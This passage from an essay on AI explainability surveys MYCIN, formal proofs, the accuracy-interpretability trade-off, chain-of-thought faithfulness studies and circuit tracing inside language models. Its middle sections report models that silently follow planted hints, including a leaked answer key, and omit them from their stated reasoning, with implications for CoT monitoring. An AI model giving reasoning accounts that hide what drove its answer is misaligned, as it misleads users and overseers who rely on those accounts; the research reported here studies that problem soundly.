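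The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, so it often considered one diagnosis before another only because somebody had entered the rule for it first. In other cases the order had a purpose that nobody had recorded. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, because its author assumed that children aren't alcoholics.

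According to Clancey, the physicians often couldn't explain the rules they followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. They didn't need the intermediate steps to treat ordinary patients. Some explanations that did circulate were wrong. For example, medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose" to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this plausible account, so it doesn't justify the rule, but the rule is still correct and the phrase still helps people remember it.

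The missing reasons can be added later. Clancey describes a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, its explanation was that drinking can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and that it weakens the patient's defences. This is a much better justification than the bare rule, but it does not faithfully explain how MYCIN reached a diagnosis, because MYCIN never used these facts.

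Making MYCIN reason through the stages of infection would have fixed that but made diagnosis harder, because a doctor often can't confirm how an organism entered the body and usually infers it from the diagnosis. Clancey therefore thought that rules good for finding a diagnosis might be poor for explaining one. Part of the conflict between performance and explanation thus existed within a logic-based system long before anyone compared it with a language model.

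An explanation also has no obvious stopping point. Asking how tetracycline builds up in bones soon leads to the chemistry of molecular bonds. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, since nobody asks why black teeth are undesirable. Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy system to answer repeated "why" questions with more and more basic knowledge. But in the smile example, a system asked why a first step is an important achievement can only cite axiom 4, unless somebody has entered a reason for that axiom.

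### Can people follow formal reasoning?

Researchers have often assumed, without checking, that people can read formal logic. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that presented formal specifications as understandable to people. None had tested this on anyone but their authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. Each person saw 30 positions in capture the flag, together with a logical specification of what the blue team's robots had to do. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no such plan existed or whether blue could follow one and still lose.

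Participants got 45% of their answers right on average. Half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so answering "valid" every time would be expected to score about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, including invalid ones, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no clear difference.

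This test was harder than reading a proof, because participants had to work out for themselves what a specification implied. But anyone who checks a knowledge base has a similar job. For example, the rule "People smile when something makes them happy" implies that even someone who gets good news during a funeral will smile, which is easy to miss when reading the rule.

There is less evidence on how well proofs themselves explain an answer. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) built tools that produce proofs in description logics, which are restricted logics for stating how classes of things are related. In this field, a "justification" is a minimal set of axioms from which the conclusion follows, without the steps in between. When that isn't enough, the tools can supply the steps in more than one way. An *elimination proof* removes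 one or more terms at each step. For example, it can remove "beverage" from "beer is a beverage" and "beverages are liquids" to get "beer is a liquid". A detailed proof shows smaller inferences.

Detailed proofs were on average 90% longer than elimination proofs, but their average step was only 10% less complex. The researchers interviewed ten people who often worked with description logics. Six found an elimination proof easier than a detailed one, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. On another task, seven preferred the steps of a proof made by a different program. The participants disagreed about whether many simple steps are better than a few difficult ones. These were opinions, and people can prefer a proof without understanding it any better.

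The elimination proofs also show that a valid proof can be unfaithful. The tools use one reasoning program to find a minimal set of axioms and another to build the steps. Every step follows, but the first program may have reached the conclusion through different steps. A proof is guaranteed to be faithful only if it records the steps the prover took. Even then, it may be too long to read or leave out what the reader wanted to know. For example, if someone asks why the sun rather than the cut grass caused the shadow, a derivation about the sun doesn't explain why the cut grass was not the cause.

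Even experts can find proofs hard to judge. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock compared beginning undergraduates with research mathematicians and found that the mathematicians sometimes appeared to disagree about whether a proof was valid.

A better interface can make a formal proof more useful. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) used language models to translate written proofs into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and to link the two versions. For example, x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1) and both factors are greater than 1. A reader of this proof can set x to 2, see that x² − 1 is now 3, and find the step that fails. The reader can also click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on.

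Sixteen computer science students studied some proofs in explorable form and others as plain text with a chatbot to help. On comprehension questions afterwards, they averaged 2.59 out of 3 for the explorable proofs and 1.67 for the others. They were no better at putting the steps of the explorable proofs in order. They rated worked examples among the most useful features. The sample was small, and the proofs were short ones about numbers, which suit this format.

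Something similar might work for the smile. A reader could change the girl's first step to her hundredth and see that axiom 4 no longer applies. This would show what axiom 4 does without making anyone read a formula.

### Does accuracy cost readability?

Many researchers believe that more accurate models are generally harder to understand. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, gives the usual argument that rule sets, decision trees and simple formulas are easy to read but often do poorly on complex tasks, whereas large neural networks can pick up patterns that simpler models miss.

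There is a mathematical version of this argument. If A is the set of all models a developer could use, and R is the set of readable ones among them, then

lowest error in R ≥ lowest error in A

because every model in R is also in A. Insisting on a readable model can therefore never lower the best possible error. But developers don't know which model is best. They have to choose one from limited examples, and a more flexible model can fit those examples without working on new ones. CoRg's network, which memorised its training questions, is an extreme case.

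Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of her main examples is a program that learns a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again after release. It looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ · number of rules

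If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The resulting list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, these three rules did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors.

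This is good evidence that a long, secret calculation can be unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand COMPAS if its owner published it. Her work on electrical failures in New York is more relevant. The algorithms she compared there differed in performance by at most 1%, and understanding the results helped her team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions considerably.

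Rudin says her objection applies particularly to structured data with meaningful features. Age and number of offences are already columns in a table, and a judge understands what each one means. Although the three rules faithfully explain how the program made its prediction, they still leave out the reasons behind them, like the tetracycline rule. They don't explain why a fourth offence should matter more than a third.

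Recent tests don't settle whether readability reduces accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks, where readable models were somewhat less accurate, and a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the most accurate model was hard to interpret. It would rank a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a readable model.

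That work concludes that an accurate model with a separate explanation can do well, because predictions based on the explanations came close to the model's own. But Rudin had already pointed out that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still be unfaithful. For example, if a model uses age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race, an explanation based on race may predict its output quite well, even though the model never uses race.

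### What happens with text

Text has no ready-made columns of data, so someone has to choose the inputs for a readable model, such as word counts. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on predicting the star rating of Amazon reviews, from one to five. The study used 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, with equal numbers for each rating, so random guessing would score 20%.

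| Method | Accuracy across the four categories |
|---|---|
| VADER, with hand-written rules and word scores | 25–32% |
| Logistic regression, which adds up weights for words | 48–54% |
| BERT, already trained on product reviews | 54–56% |

VADER's hand-written rules did badly, but its makers designed it for social media, so readability alone doesn't explain its low score. Logistic regression is also easy to inspect, since each word has a weight, and it came within two to six percentage points of BERT. In one category, adding BERT's estimate to the word weights scored 59.0%, higher than BERT alone. Atrey and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose as readability fell, but the correlation was weak and had several exceptions.

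*Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) reports good results from a simple model on college admissions essays. The model groups words into topics and adds up the topics' effects. The paper found, for example, that applicants who write about debating tend to have higher scores on the SAT, an admissions test.

Rudin's objection therefore applies to some kinds of text. The word "refund" in a review is a good clue to a low rating on its own, and "debate" is a good clue to a test score. In a COPA question, however, the same words can support either answer, and the right choice depends on facts that the text leaves out. The gap between word counting and OpenAI's first language model is 13 points on COPA, much wider than on reviews, though the difference in training data may explain part of the COPA gap.

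When language models took the lead on COPA, no working system could prove its answers on that test to an ordinary reader. Gordon's program for the triangles came closest, but he built it for a much smaller domain.

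## Do a language model's stated reasons show how it reached its answer?

If we ask a language model why the rising sun is the more likely cause of the shadow, it will write a clear paragraph about blocked light. CoRg never produced such an explanation. Many researchers treat this kind of text as showing how the model reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found the claim that a chain of thought makes a model interpretable in 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and in 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. The claim is true only if the written reasons played a part in producing the answer.

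### Explanations that people like

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's first GPT model to write reasons for answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They first paid crowd workers to explain the right answers to the training questions. They then trained GPT on these examples to write an explanation from a question and its three choices, without being shown the right answer. A second network, BERT, used the question and the explanation to choose an answer.

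BERT got 63.8% of the development questions right without explanations and 72.6% with them. The gain disappeared on a harder version of the test with five choices, where BERT scored 55.7% with explanations and 56.7% without them.

The explanations did influence BERT. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 of them to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. But a text can influence a choice without explaining it. For a question about where you can store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place that can store linens. This is false but points to the right answer, "dresser drawers", yet BERT chose something else. People who saw only the explanations guessed BERT's answer 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected by chance with three choices.

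Rajani and colleagues also had GPT write explanations after it was given an answer. These were often identical to the ones it wrote before seeing an answer, or differed only in word order or in which choice they named. A reader therefore can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation was written before or after the answer.

In a survey by Krause and Stolzenburg, 81 participants rated 20 of GPT-3.5's explanations, and 66% of the ratings were good or excellent. The participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but had no information about how GPT-3.5 had arrived at the answer. The ratings would therefore have been the same if GPT-3.5 had chosen its answers at random and then written the same explanations.

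People also tended to rate an explanation higher when they found the question easier to understand, with a correlation of 0.64. Their most common suggestion was that GPT-3.5 should explain why the other answers were wrong. A derivation about the sun leaves this out too. Krause and Stolzenburg conclude that apparently "the problem of explainability of AI decisions can be overcome easily". Their survey supports the weaker conclusion that GPT-3.5 could write explanations most people found plausible.

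### Recognising the right reason

A model that resolves a Winograd schema by using common sense should be able to tell a good reason for the answer from a bad one. *WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020) tested this with 2,865 reasons for the answers to the 273 standard sentences. People wrote some of the reasons, and the language model GPT-2 wrote others. For "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", a good reason for choosing the fish is that hungry things tend to eat. A bad reason is that the worm is being eaten, which someone had written for a paired sentence where "it" refers to the worm.

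The best model, a version of RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande, resolved 87.55% of the schemas but classified only 58.18% of the reasons correctly. Labeling every reason bad would have been correct for 55.67% of them. Training on some of the reasons raised the best score on the rest to 77.77%.

Some of the fault lay with the test. He, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *WINOLOGIC* that the test's crowd workers had accepted "it is a game" as a reason why "it" refers to the trophy. The researchers instead wrote axioms for the schemas by hand, used a theorem prover to confirm that the right answers followed, and translated the axioms into English. They then changed a few words in each sentence to make a false version. For example, the true sentence that a person who isn't strong enough can't lift another person became the false sentence that a person who is way too strong can't.

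No model got more than 58% of these sentences right, when guessing would average 50%. Six students agreed with the intended labels about 94% of the time. The students were a necessary check, because the prover confirmed only that the answer followed from the axiom, not that the axiom was true. The axiom behind the example is

Poss(lift(x, y), s) ⇔ Strong(x, s)

It means that x can lift y in situation s if and only if x is strong, so any strong person could lift a house.

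These results come from GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019. Those models couldn't reliably answer a direct question about reasons, so researchers had to compare the probabilities of sentences or train an extra classifier. Today anyone can ask a model which of two reasons is better, so the old scores are weak evidence about current models.

Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't show that a model's explanations are faithful. The model may recognise the right reason for an answer without having used that reason to reach it, as a student who copied the answer from a neighbour might.

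### Planting a hint

To check whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know something about what caused the answer. One way is to supply a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their hints included an expert's supposed opinion and patterns in the position of the answers (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which criticizes how people use such results, describes the design as sets of similar cases that differ in one biasing feature. That feature affected the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their stated reasons.

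*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the method to models trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

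Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions on academic subjects. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the option in the hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain acknowledged the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
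| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. The size of a model made little difference.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in this experiment, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his blunter hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A second method of classifying the same chains, which began with a keyword search, gave a rate of 94.8%. The experiment may also have counted some changes that the hints didn't cause. A model that switched from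 the right answer to a wrong one for an unrelated reason would pick the hinted option about a third of the time.

A user who reads only the final reply learns much less. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains contained words related to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the chains and none of the replies did. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a reply that gives little more than the chosen letter would leave out the rest of the reasoning too.

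Mentioning the hint doesn't make the rest of the chain informative either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that when a question contained a hint, usually no step in the chain contributed much to the model's final answer, including any step that mentioned the hint. The hint may have settled the answer before the model wrote anything. This fits a finding cited in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) that measurements taken inside a model before it starts writing can predict whether it will use a hint, and do so as accurately as a reader of the whole chain.

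Experiments with planted hints are artificial, and they show more about what can go wrong than about how often it does. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning with ordinary prompts, but in a relatively small share of cases.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A network spreads its computation over a huge number of values, so any paragraph about that computation has to leave most of it out.

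Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on science and general-knowledge questions. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint in the prompt. The researchers then replaced these chains with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed about 60%. Some chains had therefore helped to produce the answer even though they left out the hint.

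They also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the metadata or was a black square marking an option, more attempts barely raised the chance of a mention.

The 90% is less reassuring than it looks. If a model mentions the professor with probability p in each attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is

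1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This reaches 0.89 when p is only 0.13. So a model could leave the professor out of 87% of its chains and still score well on this measure, but a user normally reads just one chain.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that when a chain of thought omits a hint, the rest of the chain isn't necessarily false or irrelevant. But someone who asks about a model's answer usually wants to know why it chose that answer over another. If the model would have answered differently without the professor's opinion, a chain that discusses only the chemistry leaves out what they most need to know.

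### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can also interfere with the chain of thought. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer without any of the reasoning, the reasoning probably wasn't needed.

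Let m(x) be the share of answers that already match the final one when the model has only a fraction x of its chain. Lanham and colleagues summarised the results for each test as the area above this curve:

AOC = ∫₀¹ (1 − m(x)) dx

An area of 0 means that cutting the chain never changed an answer. An area of 0.1 means that, averaged over all the places to cut, a tenth of the answers were different. Five of the eight tests gave these results:

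| Test | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from an exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The complete chain of reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and ARC Easy. HellaSwag, the closest of the eight tests to COPA, was the only one on which writing out reasons made the model less accurate.

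Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning, and in one problem the answer clearly depended on the written steps. The problem states that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 0.3 · 0.24, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the middle of the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

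Two further experiments tested whether chains of thought help for reasons a reader couldn't see. Replacing a chain with a row of dots gave the model as much text to process but did not improve its accuracy. Paraphrasing the chain left accuracy almost unchanged. For this model, the benefit came from the meaning of the text, not from extra computation alone or a code hidden in the wording.

None of this proves that a chain of thought is faithful. A chain can affect the answer but omit a planted hint that the model used, or have no effect on the answer and still correctly describe how the network reached it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning.

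Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models can rely less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. In addition problems, models also relied less on their written steps as they grew or the sums got easier, because the larger model could more often answer directly. Lanham and colleagues suggest using a less capable model when faithful reasoning is important. The trade-off between accuracy and explanation would then exist among language models too, not only between language models and theorem provers.

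### When the answer settles

Newer experiments show much the same difference between easy and hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at different points in their chains of thought and forced them to answer. Another language model read the same unfinished chains and tried to identify the answer each was leading to.

On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that mostly requires recall, the forced answers usually matched the final ones from the start, but the reader couldn't find those answers in the text until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers began near chance and improved as the chain went on. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate as the reader's guesses, which suggests the model was working out the answer in the text. The match was less close for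 GPT-OSS-120B, so even on hard questions the answer appeared late in its chain.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated the probability of each answer after every step of a model's chain of thought. The probability often shifted between several answers, then settled on one in a single step, well before the chain ended. The remaining steps left it unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the chains by up to 55% with hardly any loss of accuracy. The later text may still contain good reasons for the answer, but it did not help produce the answer, and an ordinary reader cannot tell from the text where the useful part ends.

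Chains of thought can still help a reader trace mistakes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that models were rarely locked into a wrong answer from the start. This happened in 1% to 3% of the responses from ordinary models and in 12.4% of those from a model trained to reason at length. In most cases, something during the reasoning made the wrong answer more likely.

### Predicting other answers from the explanation

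A useful explanation should also help us predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. Other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The gain is measured as a share of the largest possible improvement:

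gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain information about its decision that other models' explanations lack.

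However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Either the principle had not decided the first answer, or the model applied it inconsistently.

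This is the best evidence that stated reasons contain real information about a model, but it does not show that they describe the cause of an answer. An explanation can predict decisions by mentioning something that the system never used, as in Rudin's example of race and criminal records. The comparison with other models' explanations makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The questions were also mostly about profiles of patients, employees and bank customers, with a short list of features that could matter, whereas COPA questions have no such list.

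*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model may give a different answer, or a different explanation, when someone repeats the question. Asking for an explanation can even lower the model's accuracy, so it may behave somewhat differently when it explains itself than when it only answers.

### Tasks that need the written steps

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring a model even if it omits some of what influenced the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests thinking of the chain more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a story about the model's reasoning. Tracking a ball hidden under one of several cups through many swaps is such a task, and a reader can check the notes the model relies on.

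The hint experiments give this view some support. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot found that 11 models often used simple hints without mentioning them, but seldom did so when using the hint required a calculation.

Ordinary commonsense questions are mostly easy. A capable model can correctly choose the rising sun without writing anything first, so even if it does state the principle about blocked light, the principle may have had no effect on its choice. The HellaSwag and MMLU results make this a reasonable suspicion, although neither experiment used COPA and the HellaSwag results come from an old model.

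The written reasons can still justify the answer. Almost any adult can check that a shadow needs light and that cutting grass doesn't produce any, whereas few people could check a chain of reasoning about graduate-level chemistry. For everyday questions, stated reasons are least reliable as an account of what the model did, but they are also easiest to check as an argument. Checking the argument helps us decide whether to accept this answer, but it doesn't let us predict whether the model will use the same principle when asked about a shadow cast by a streetlamp.

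We can sometimes test whether a stated reason affected a model's answer by changing the fact it mentions. In Wunderlich's car-wash test, models that recommended walking usually gave the short distance as their reason. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested switched to recommending driving when the distance was longer. The two experiments used different wording and mostly different models, but together they suggest that the stated reason was a cause of the wrong answer. Such an explanation doesn't justify the answer, but it is useful because it shows where the models went wrong.

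## Can the reasons be read from inside a language model?

Anyone who has a language model's parameters can record every calculation behind an answer. Unlike a chain of thought, this record is complete and certain to be faithful, because it is the computation itself. But a large model's record would contain hundreds of billions of operations per word piece, and a reader could not recognise a sun or a shadow in any of them. Researchers who look inside language models want a much shorter description that people can understand and that is still true of the model.

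### Why there is no list of rules

A transformer does much of its work in *neurons*, units that each combine the numbers they receive into a new number, their activity. It would be convenient if one neuron stood for the sun, another for shadows, and the connection between them for an axiom about blocked light. But training only adjusts the network to predict words well, and a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it uses combinations of them. Here is an invented case with three concepts and two neurons:

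| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| sun | 1 | 0 |
| shadow | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| grass | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later part of the network checks for a concept by multiplying the two activities by that concept's pair of numbers and adding the results. If the text is about the sun, the check for "sun" gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, so only the right one is positive. The checks still work if the sun and a shadow appear together. If all three concepts appear at once, their numbers cancel out and the network can't detect any of them, so the arrangement works only when few concepts are active at a time.

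We can't tell from neuron 1 alone whether the text is about shadows or grass. In a *distributed representation* like this one, one concept involves several neurons and one neuron is involved in several concepts. The weights that connect such neurons are also involved in many facts, so we can't read a rule off a single weight.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 that makes the word "John" more likely both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. However, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They conclude that facts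 are spread across neurons but still readable.

For several years, researchers mostly avoided neurons and trained a second network to break their activity down into *features*, a much larger set of units of which only a few are active at once. More recently, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description in terms of neurons can be just as sparse, which could make the second network unnecessary. The company Goodfire has reached a similar view, but *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that such results depend on which texts the researchers used. An explanation of a model's insides should help us predict what the model does with unfamiliar text better than reading the prompt would.

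### From clues to causes

The simplest way to investigate an answer is to measure which words in the question mattered. If a is the answer, q the question and q₋ᵢ the question without word i, one such score is

score(i) = log P(a | q) − log P(a | q₋ᵢ)

In an invented example, a model gives "the sun was rising" a probability of 0.96, which falls to 0.60 without the word "shadow" and to 0.95 without "over". The score is 0.47 for "shadow" and 0.01 for "over", so "shadow" affected the probability far more. Trinh and Le's ratios for the words in a Winograd schema give similar information. But a program that only counts words would also depend heavily on "shadow", so we can't tell from the score whether the model used any knowledge about light.

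A *probe* reads a property from the network's internal activity. Researchers record the activity h, a long list of numbers, for many sentences that they have labelled, for example as being about things that do or don't block light. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, h contains information about what blocks light. That doesn't mean the model uses it. The activity presumably also contains information about whether the text is in English or German, which has nothing to do with choosing the sun over the cut grass.

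To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes. This method, called intervention, is the strongest of these methods because it tests for a cause. But if the answer stays the same, the model may still normally use the information and have a second way to reach the same answer.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

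The best-known intervention of this kind is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably work out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model could have done the same, but it could also have memorised a similar sentence or associated Dallas directly with Austin.

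Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the output of Haiku's neurons using 30 million features. They labelled features by looking at the texts in which each one was active, so a feature that responds to passages about Texas counts as a "Texas" feature. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the influence of a feature s on a later feature t as

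A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection for this particular prompt. With invented numbers, a "Dallas" feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 would add 3 to the input of a "Texas" feature. Adding up all such influences gives the feature's total input.

The result is a graph in which the points are features and the arrows are influences. After the researchers grouped similar features by hand, the graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas". The "Texas" group and another labelled "say a capital" both led to "say Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

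This graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity:

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" becomes less active, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" becomes less active, but "Texas" hardly changes |
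| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, the researchers found the California features by running the same analysis on a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model gave the capital of California. This is strong evidence that the model's answer depended on an internal representation of the state. Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but only when the researchers activated their features more strongly.

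### A chain, but not the only one

A theorem prover could answer the question from two facts:

stateOf(Dallas, Texas)
capitalOf(Texas, Austin)

The prover would use one fact to get from Dallas to Texas and another to get from Texas to Austin. If we replaced Texas with California after the first step, and the knowledge base contained California's capital, the prover would also answer "Sacramento". In both systems, the second step works with whichever state it receives. Haiku therefore seems more likely to be using a general relation between states and capitals than recalling one memorised sentence.

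But the graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". These give Haiku some support for "Austin" that bypasses Texas, whereas a prover without the fact that Dallas is in Texas would derive nothing. Haiku's answer thus came partly from a two-step chain and partly from an association of the kind that word counting relies on. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, features for Jordan and a general tendency to name a sport after the word "sport" both pushed it towards "basketball".

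The labels are also less precise than a prover's symbols. A proof uses the same symbol, *Texas*, in both facts, and the second step is valid only because of that. The graph's "Texas" is a name that people gave to a group of features with related meanings. One of these features was active mainly in texts about the state's law and government, which don't matter here.

State capitals are also an easy case for this comparison. They are taught in school, so they fall outside common sense as Davis defines it, and they come in pairs, which makes a swap easy to design. It is much less clear what researchers should substitute for the principle that a shadow forms only when something blocks the light.

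### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are selected successes, and they write that even in those cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

One reason is that the imitation isn't very accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best version for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. When the features replaced the original neurons throughout, the most likely next word matched the original model's only 50% of the time. The researchers therefore add correction terms to the imitation for each prompt they study, which make its numbers match the original's exactly. These terms can influence the answer, but nobody can interpret them.

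The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which words to take information from. In a transformer, *attention* moves information from one word to another. The researchers copy the attention pattern from the original model and hold it fixed, so the graph shows what information moved but not why. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention, which the graph can't show.

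A missing step is therefore hard to interpret. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model writes rhymes, they found features for the planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the other half, either the model hadn't planned a rhyme or the features didn't capture the plan. A failed search by Cyc is similarly hard to interpret.

### Following a pronoun through the network

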